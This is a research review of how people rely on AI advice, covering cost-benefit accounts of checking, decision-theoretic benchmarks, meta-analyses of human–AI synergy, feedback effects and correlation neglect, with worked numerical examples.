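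Participants were less confident after seeing the conflicting estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. Counting only how many people switched would miss the effect on those who rejected the estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because every participant received advice, and people asked twice about a guess they can't check might become less sure of it anyway.

Confidence also predicted who kept to their own judgement. Soleimanof and Neufeld found that, among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, it made less difference to whether people took the advice. Some of the people who kept to their own judgement therefore had good reason to, particularly as the AI's estimate contained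 no information about the other player.

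## The view that reliance follows accuracy and effort

Some researchers think a single account can explain both why people defer to AI and why they stubbornly keep to their own judgement. On this view, people weigh what they expect to gain by checking an AI's answer against the effort of checking it. Following an AI that is usually right can then be sensible, particularly when its answers are hard to check.

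### When checking is worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this comparison as a formula. A person can either accept the AI's answer or work out the answer alone. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and working it out takes effort, which the formula treats as a cost in money. Working it out pays only if:

(person's accuracy − AI's accuracy) × (reward + penalty) > cost of effort

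The formula adds the reward to the penalty because replacing a wrong answer with a right one earns the reward and avoids the penalty.

Suppose a clerk sorts e-mails with a tool that is right 80% of the time. If the clerk checks each message, the clerk is right 90% of the time. A right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and checking takes effort that the clerk values at 3 cents. Accepting the tool's label earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cents per message on average. Checking earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 3 = 5 cents. The clerk does better by accepting every label, although this doubles the number of mistakes. Small changes to the example reverse the result:

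| Situation | Average earnings from accepting | Average earnings from checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 cents | 5 cents | Accept |
| Reward and penalty rise to 50 cents | 30 cents | 37 cents | Check |
| Checking costs 1 cent | 6 cents | 7 cents | Check |
| The tool is right only 60% of the time | 2 cents | 5 cents | Check |

In the first situation the clerk follows all of the tool's wrong advice, so an experimenter would record the highest possible rate of over-reliance. Holstein and colleagues note that this can happen even when people know both accuracy figures and reason perfectly. They still call it over-reliance but attribute it to the payment scheme. Whether the clerk has made a mistake also depends on whose interests we count, because the clerk does the checking while the employer may bear most of the loss from a missed scam.

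Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for right answers that people work out alone. To cancel the cost of effort, the bonus must equal that cost divided by the person's accuracy, which is about 3.3 cents for the clerk. They tested the idea on 180 people, who each classified 30 distorted photographs with help from DenseNet-161, an image classifier. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus a bonus if they had solved the image themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on every image, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where the classifier's confidence was low.

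Paying people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance and improved performance when the bonus was aimed at images where the AI was weak. When the bonus applied to every image, people pursued the extra money at the expense of accuracy. Participants therefore responded to what checking earned them, as the account predicts.

### Mazes, explanations and pay

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the account more fully. In earlier experiments, explaining an AI's answers had not stopped people from accepting wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because checking the explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task.

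In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes. People working alone in pilot tests were right on 83.5%, so neither was clearly more accurate.

Some participants also saw an explanation, as a highlighted path on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggested exit was wrong, the explanation showed a path that went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then did the main mazes without it. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

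| What the researchers varied | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with no explanation | Higher |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Lower on hard mazes, no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | Higher on medium and hard mazes |
| Path turns blue after it crosses a wall | Fell to zero on hard mazes |
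| 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent | Lower on hard mazes |

In the fifth experiment, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This suggests they recognised which explanations saved them work.

The payment result fits the formula well. Someone who could solve every maze would raise their accuracy from 80% to 100% by checking. At 1 cent per maze, that is worth 0.2 cents on average, which hardly justifies tracing a route through 2,500 squares. At 50 cents per maze, it is worth 10 cents. In the first three experiments, participants received $4 however well they did, so they had no financial reason to check. Those who did must have had other reasons, and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

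The evidence for this account has some gaps. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighting would also reduce over-reliance in medium mazes, but it did not. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. Before the maze studies, the team stopped two similar studies early because the effects looked small. In those studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the team thinks that skimming five paragraphs for an answer took little more effort than reading one. Effort may therefore matter less in tasks where it varies less than it does between a small maze and a very large one.

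The explanations were also unusually helpful, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may be easy to read but still leave the mistake hard to find. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares aids for checking AI answers about documents. People who saw a language model's explanation of the answer relied on the AI more than those who had only the document, and they missed errors as a result. An aid that supplied supporting information without recommending a decision lowered reliance, but people tended to rely on the AI too little.

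### Whether people judge the effort correctly

The formula assumes that people know how much time and effort checking takes and how accurate they and the AI are. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested one of these assumptions by asking how much time and effort people expect AI to save. Their three studies had 2,691 participants and used 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

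| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long they would take without the chatbot, but they overestimated how much time it would save. They expected it to save about 56 seconds, and it saved about 8. On the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower, partly because writing a prompt took longer than answering the question. People also overestimated how much mental effort the chatbot would save them.

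Using the chatbot did not correct these errors. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were also more likely to overestimate the time it saved.

These studies are about whether people consult an AI, not whether they accept its wrong answers. But they weaken the claim that heavy use of AI is a sensible way to save effort. People may weigh effort against benefits, as the maze experiments suggest, but misjudge how much effort is involved.

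### Comparing people with an ideal user

To say that people rely on an AI too much, researchers need a standard for the right amount. Guo and colleagues take theirs from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They work out how well an ideal user would do with the same information, then divide a real person's shortfall into two parts.

The 100 scam messages from the earlier example can show how this works. Person A and Person B each got 70 right alone, the tool got 80, and they disagreed with it on 30. Suppose that 18 of these disagreements concerned English messages, of which the tool was right on 16. The other 12 concerned messages in a foreign language, of which the tool was right on only 4. The calculation has four steps:

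1. **Baseline.** Find the better of two simple policies, always keeping one's own answer (70) or always following the tool (80). The baseline is 80.
2. **Benchmark.** Imagine an ideal user who sees each message and both answers, and who knows how often each is right on messages of that kind. This user follows the tool on the English messages and keeps their own answer on the others. With the 60 messages that both got right from the start, the score is 60 + 16 + 8 = 84. Combining the two judgements can therefore add at most 4 right answers to the baseline.
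3. **Benchmark at the person's own switch rate.** The ideal user switches to the tool's answer in 18 disagreements, but A and B each switched in 24. An ideal user who had to switch 24 times would accept the tool's label on all 18 English messages and on 6 of the foreign ones. The expected score is 60 + 16 + 2 + 4 = 82.
4. **Actual score.** Person A scored 82 and Person B scored 78.

The difference between steps 2 and 3 is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The difference between steps 3 and 4 is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which they call discrimination loss. They express both as a share of the most that combining the two judgements could add, which is 4 answers here.

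| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 2 answers (50%) | 2 answers (50%) |
| Discrimination loss | 0 answers (0%) | 4 answers (100%) |

Both people switched to the tool's answer too often. Given the available information, Person A made the best choice of which messages to switch for, but Person B did not. Advising both to trust the tool less would address all of A's shortfall but only a third of B's.

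Even the ideal user follows 12 of the tool's 20 wrong labels, which the usual measure would record as an over-reliance rate of 60%.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three published experiments. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. But the excess lowered their performance very little, and most of the gap between them and an ideal user came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it.

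In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who answered before seeing the advice came closer to relying on it the right amount than those who saw it from the start, but were slightly worse at telling which advice to accept.

The method counts what people earn from their answers but not the effort of reaching them, which limits how well it can test the view that reliance follows effort. It assumes that the ideal user can think without effort, so some of the loss it records may come from people sensibly choosing to save effort. The ideal user also knows how often the AI is right on each kind of case, and participants may never have had that information.

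### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that missing information undermines many claims about bias. They say researchers can call a decision biased only if an ideal reasoner could have worked out the best decision from the information participants were given. They also say researchers should judge a decision by the information available at the time, not by its outcome. For example, taking an umbrella because rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry.

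Participants therefore need to know their options, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about how often each outcome occurs to estimate its probability. Hullman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI with 80% accuracy predicts whether each flight will be delayed and gives a vaguely described confidence score. Participants aren't told how common delays are.

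That omission matters because the same prediction should lead to different decisions depending on how common delays are. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 100 flights in 1,000 are delayed, it correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900, so only 31% of the flights it flags will be late. If half of all flights are delayed, the figure is 80%. Participants can't tell which of these cases they are in, so the finding that they followed the AI's mistakes doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

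Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and 39 of them had a task that fitted their framework. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such conclusions. At least 14 of the 39 paid participants the same amount however well they did.

Hullman and colleagues object to calling people biased for failing to use information they never had. They accept that a randomised experiment can show that an AI made people's decisions more or less accurate, and they do not assume that people are rational.

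The argument is also much weaker when participants can work out the right answer themselves. In the bat-and-ball puzzles that Shaw and Nave used, the answer follows from the numbers in the question, so an ideal reasoner doesn't need to know how often the chatbot is right. The same applies to mazes, where anyone can trace the path. People in both sets of experiments accepted wrong answers that the material in front of them contradicted. The argument does apply to Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, where the advice was deliberately wrong and nothing on the screen showed the right answer.

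The puzzles and mazes still don't show that accepting those answers was irrational, because solving them takes effort. Shaw and Nave's participants had no financial reason to make that effort in the first two experiments. But in the third, the group with rewards and feedback still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. That would be reasonable only if checking took a lot of effort or they were very confident in the chatbot.

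### Learning when to rely on an AI

If people weigh accuracy against effort, they should rely on an AI best when they know how good both they and the AI are and can judge each case easily. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, at the University of California, Irvine, created roughly these conditions in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, published in 2022. They had 132 people each sort 256 noisy images into 16 categories.

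On 192 of the images, participants could see which categories an AI rated as likely, with darker shading for greater confidence. They worked alone on the other 64. The AI was again one of three image classifiers, this time versions of VGG-19 that ranged from less accurate than people to more accurate. Participants learned the right answer after every image.

Participants did better with the AI than alone, whichever version they had. Even the least accurate version helped, because people used it on images where it could add something. If they had always accepted its suggestions, they would have done worse than they did alone. The researchers also calculated a theoretical maximum by counting an image as correct whenever either the person or the AI had classified it correctly. Participants' accuracy was close to this maximum, even though reaching it would require knowing in advance who was right.

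Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons for this result. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they are unsure. Participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think about it. The feedback let them learn when the AI was reliable. Participants also had to classify at least four of five practice images correctly to take part, which probably excluded some careless people. Few people who ask a chatbot about law or medicine have these advantages.

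Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, conclude from this and other studies that people learn to take account of an AI's accuracy and their own confidence when they make many decisions and see the consequences of relying on it. Steyvers and Kumar contrast this with Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, where people chose a forecaster only once and did not learn how that choice turned out. They also cite evidence that people can adjust without feedback, by judging an AI on questions whose answers they know. Cao and Huang's participants may have done this on the easy puzzles.

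Repeated decisions can also make people less careful. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), noted that many experiments ask for 20 to 50 decisions in a row. They wondered whether participants over-rely because of fatigue, in which case laboratory results would exaggerate the problem. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, suggested an answer and was wrong on one in every five biographies. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

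Over-reliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies, or 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single session, the time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Both trends suggest that people put in less effort as they continued.

Short sessions did not consistently reduce over-reliance. Among people who had them, over-reliance fell slightly over time for those who saw no explanations but rose for those who did. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' overall rates between the two formats. The groups had only about 12 people each, and participants with short sessions complained about how many there were, so the format may not have been less tiring.

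Zhang and colleagues also point out that people may come to trust an AI more as they use it. Some of that trust could be reasonable here, because the AI was right four times out of five. But a long series of decisions does not necessarily lead to poor reliance. The people who sorted noisy images made five times as many decisions and still came close to the theoretical maximum, perhaps because they found out after each image whether they had been right to rely on the AI.

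## Whether a person with AI outperforms both alone

The people who sorted noisy images came close to the theoretical maximum for a person and an AI together. Any task where someone chooses between their own answer and an AI's has a similar maximum. Synergy depends on how far that maximum exceeds what the better of the two achieves alone, and on how well people choose between the answers.

### How much room there is for synergy

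Someone who chooses between two answers can't be right when both are wrong. The ceiling is therefore the share of cases in which at least one of the two is right:

ceiling = accuracy of the better of the two + share of cases in which only the other is right

A less accurate partner can help a more accurate one only by being right on cases the other gets wrong. In the scam example, the tool labels 80 of 100 messages correctly and the person is right on 10 of the other 20, so the pair could get at most 90 right by choosing between their answers. If the person were right only on messages the tool also got right, the maximum would be 80, and there could be no synergy however well the person chose.

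When the person's errors and the AI's errors are unrelated, the ceiling follows from the two error rates:

ceiling = 1 − (person's error rate × AI's error rate)

With error rates of 30% and 20%, unrelated errors would coincide on 6% of cases, so the ceiling would be 94%. The ceiling is lower in the scam example because the person and the tool both mislabel 10 of the 100 messages.

The next table applies the formula to a person who is right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

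| AI's accuracy | Ceiling | Most that combining can add to the better of the two | Disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 18 points | 61% |
| 70% | 91% | 21 points | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 37% |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 21% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 3.5 points | 11% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 2% |

A person and an AI can gain the most from working together when they are equally accurate. As the AI improves, the possible gain shrinks and choosing between their answers gets harder. Someone working with a 95% accurate AI is right in only about one disagreement in nine. They beat the AI only if more than half of the labels they overrule are wrong, so they have to recognise the few disagreements in which they are right and accept the AI's label in nearly all the others.

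### Combining judgements made separately

One way to avoid the difficulty is to have the person and the AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, then combine the two answers with a formula, so that the person doesn't have to choose between them.

Suppose scams and genuine messages are equally common. A person is 70% sure that a message is a scam, and a tool gives a 90% probability that it is genuine. If both percentages are well founded and rest on separate evidence, multiplying their odds gives the combined odds. The person's odds that the message is genuine are 3 to 7 and the tool's are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 27 to 7, or a 79% chance that it is genuine. If the person had been 95% sure of a scam, the combined odds would have been 9 to 19, and a scam would have been more likely.

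Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested a more elaborate version of this method. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers from the 2010s sorted the same 4,800 images. A statistical model learned from images with known answers how much weight to give each source's confidence, then combined the judgements of a person and a classifier, two people, or two classifiers.

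A person and a classifier made more varied mistakes than two people or two classifiers did. The correlation between their judgements was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Adding a classifier to a person could therefore help more than adding a second person, even when the classifier was less accurate than the person. Beating a pair of people is a harder test than synergy, because two people combined already did better than one.

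The mixed pair had an advantage only when the person and the classifier had similar accuracy. With AlexNet, which the researchers single out for its low accuracy, the mixed pair did not always beat two people. The researchers calculated that the advantage would hold for larger differences in accuracy, though still within limits, if human and machine judgements were completely uncorrelated.

The combination's accuracy depended heavily on confidence ratings. On the most distorted images, it was right 74.8% of the time when the model used both sources' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes with particular categories. It was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, because the model then had little basis for choosing between them when they disagreed.

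Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a method they call the hybrid confirmation tree, which needs no statistical model. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, on tasks ranging from skin lesions to fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

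The difference came from how people handled disagreement. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 20% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong. They told good advice from bad to some extent, but mostly kept their own answer.

| Out of 100 cases | Number of cases | Settled correctly by a person with advice | Settled correctly by a separate tiebreaker |
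|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |

Tiebreakers were much worse than advised people at rejecting the AI's mistakes, because people working separately tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Tiebreakers still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

These results come from a simulation in which Berger and colleagues paired answers that people had already given without AI. A real tiebreaker who knew that two judges had disagreed might decide differently. The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it does not guarantee synergy. In datasets where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, the tree only narrowed the gap.

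### What pooled experiments found

Most experiments show people the AI's advice and leave the choice to them. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for their 2024 meta-analysis and kept the 74 that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or measured performance in several ways, so the meta-analysis pooled 370 results.

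To compare experiments that score performance differently, they used Hedges' g:

g = (average score with AI − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The effect size g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, then reduced slightly to correct for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means that people with AI average about 76. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Augmentation compares people with AI to people alone, while synergy compares them to whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

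| Result | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

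People performed better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, looked more promising than choosing from fixed options, but there were only 34 results for them, so the gain could be zero.

The largest difference depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks.

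| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. The similar room for improvement on both tasks supports the idea that choosing made the difference. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, choosing correctly whenever either was right would have given about 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds, roughly 14 or 15 points above the better of the two alone. People with AI scored 9 points above the better of the two on the birds and 4 points below it on the reviews.

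However, people could produce a similar pattern without being any better at judging advice in one task than in the other. Suppose that in both tasks they had switched to right advice in 34% of cases and kept their own right answers in 80%, the average rates in the ten datasets. If errors were again unrelated, they would have scored about 63% on the reviews, 10 points below the AI, and about 81% on the birds, level with the person alone. People who mostly keep their own answers do well when those answers are better than the AI's. The actual participants scored higher than this in both tasks, so such a habit doesn't fully explain their results.

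The averages are a poor guide to any particular use of AI, because almost all the variation in the results (97.7% for synergy) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured studies showing augmentation, which would inflate the +0.64 average, but found none for synergy.

The experiments in that analysis mostly predate chatbots. For their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and by 26 October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was +0.53. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone, and for these synergy was −0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, synergy was −0.20.

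That suggests more fluent AI systems have not solved the problem, but it doesn't establish that synergy has become rarer, because the two analyses cover different tasks and their confidence intervals overlap. Synergy was higher in experiments where the person and the AI did different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the most recent models are probably underrepresented.

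### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to overrule an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the poor average result for people working with AI partly reflects experiments that gave them no chance to learn this. They reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback in any condition, and those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 results.

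| Conditions | Results | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the loss for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Among conditions with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher when people also got feedback, though the interval for that difference runs from 0 to 0.94. Among conditions without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check, case by case, whether the AI was right.

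This is a correlation, because none of the studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen different tasks. In the noisy-image experiment, participants received feedback but were also experts at the task. Since synergy is more common when people are good at the task, their skill could explain an effect that seems to come from feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each of the other characteristics in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the effect had the same direction every time. But they controlled for only one characteristic at a time, and the 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from at most ten papers.

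A randomised trial could test whether feedback teaches people when to rely on an AI. It would randomly assign people to six groups, all doing the same task. Four groups would use the same AI, with explanations, feedback, both or neither. The other two would work without the AI, one of them with feedback, because feedback may also make people better at the task itself. After a training period, all six groups would do a final set of cases without feedback. If feedback teaches people when to rely on the AI, the groups that had it should gain more from the AI on the final cases than the groups that didn't, and improved skill at the task should not account for the difference.

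The result is uncertain because feedback can also discourage people from using a good adviser, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying odds, as in the scam calculation, gives the right answer only when the two judgements rest on separate evidence. If a person and an AI both suspect a message because of the same misspelt address, the AI's agreement adds no evidence, and treating it as confirmation makes the person too confident.

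*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of when correlation neglect makes a person with AI less accurate. The person and the AI each hold a set of clues about a question with two possible answers. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone with correlation neglect ignores the overlap and adds all of the AI's evidence to their own, while an ideal user discounts the part they already had.

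The next table applies their formula to a person who is right 76% of the time alone and who trusts the AI fully.

| Overlap | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Ideal user with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.3% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 50% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.5% |

In the top row, a weak AI makes the person slightly less accurate than they are alone, because it mostly repeats what they know. In the middle row, the pair is more accurate than either alone. In the bottom row, the AI is strong enough to do better alone than the pair does, because the person gives too much weight to their own evidence. An ideal user never does worse than either source alone, but ignoring the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point in these examples.

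In the model, when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows, someone who distrusts it does better than someone who trusts it fully, because distrust reduces the double counting of that shared information.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an initial answer, saw a response from one of two language models and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people.

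| Model | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers averaged 61.2% before they saw a response and 82.4% afterwards, a very large improvement. Workers with GPT-4o did not outperform GPT-4o alone, and the small advantage of workers with Llama over Llama alone could easily be due to chance.

The shortfall with GPT-4o arose mainly because workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal user would have given it, not because of double counting. The researchers estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. By their formula, at the level of trust they measured, an AI could make people worse only if the overlap were above about 86%. The data also ruled out workers ignoring overlap completely. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), a news article from the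 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens with double counting as a key finding, but that finding comes from the theory.

The researchers call this "undertrust", which assumes that workers could tell how strong the AI's evidence was. The researchers measured that strength by asking the model each question up to 50 times and counting its right answers, which the workers could not do. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect missing information, the problem Hullman and colleagues found in many other experiments. Answering first may also have made workers more attached to their own view.

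To estimate how much better-judged reliance would improve accuracy, the researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, but it did not beat GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was poor.

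Underweighting and double counting can occur together. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists made both mistakes and, on average, gained nothing from an AI's predictions.

### Stronger AI and the final decision

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much room a more recent model leaves for people to improve on its answers. They tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions from nine sources that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception in conversations. More than 420 people answered the questions without help. The researchers dropped one source from the main comparison because the model got 98.3% of its questions right.

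On the eight remaining sources, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of up to three people 49.9%. The majority beat the model on only one of these sources, by one question out of 60. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given an accuracy of about 78%.

A rule that chose between the person and the model according to their confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. The gain was small because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the confidence scores were little help in choosing the better answer.

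The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, less than one question behind out of the 122 tested. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

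Stronger models also raise the standard that human overseers have to meet. Suppose two people, each right 70% of the time, both disagree with an AI, and everyone's errors are unrelated. On a question with two possible answers, the odds that the two people are right are 49 to 9 before counting the AI's view, the same as for a single judge who is right about 84% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, and nobody has any further information about the case, its answer is more likely to be right even when both people disagree with it. Using the second person to settle disagreements between the first person and the AI would then give worse results than the AI alone.

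Steyvers and Kumar note that in many experiments, participants do better with AI than alone simply because the AI is more accurate, so they could improve just by copying it. The two researchers add that it is then unclear why a person should take part at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons to involve one.

A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that average accuracy is the wrong measure because people supervise AI in high-stakes settings to catch rare, serious errors, which averages can hide. The referee added that in software even a 0.1% error rate can be crippling. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the paper that a person who reduces such errors may be worth keeping even where the AI is better on average, and they recommend scores that weight each kind of mistake by how serious it is.

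With the 95% accurate AI from the first table, a person who is right in one disagreement out of nine makes about eight needless corrections for every useful one. Overruling the AI in every disagreement is still worthwhile if accepting one of its mistakes is more than eight times as bad as making a needless correction. That could easily be true if the mistake is paying a false invoice and the correction is a phone call to the supplier. But this works only if the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, because the calls are wasted if both miss the same well-made forgeries.

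Another possibility is to let the AI decide when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models share a small maze with a human player. On each turn, the model either moved its own marker or gave the move to the person, and the team won when either marker reached the target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved all 50 test mazes alone by the shortest route. With a partner, it always took the first move itself when its own route was shorter or the two routes were equal. When the person's route was shorter, it gave them the first move 82.5% of the time. Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, involved the person about equally often regardless of who was closer.

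The stronger model therefore asked for help mainly when the person could contribute something. But the person's only advantage was a better starting position, which the model could see on its map. The model did not have to recognise when the person's judgement was better than its own, which GPT-5-mini's confidence scores failed to show. The human players were four of the researchers. On the first move, none of the models handed over a turn without recommending a direction.

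## Conditions under which over-reliance appears

Some conditions change how willing people are to follow any AI advice, while others change how easily they can tell right advice from wrong. Both can affect over-reliance, so how often people follow wrong advice doesn't show by itself which of the two has changed.

### Harder tasks

The 2021 crowd-counting study is the most direct evidence that people rely on algorithms more as a task gets harder. In its three online experiments, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their guess. The researchers told them that the estimate came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people, and only this label differed.

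In the first experiment, people gave advice more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, whichever label it carried. The weight of advice rose by 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the statistical model. The algorithm label raised the weight by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by only a further 0.04 on hard ones.

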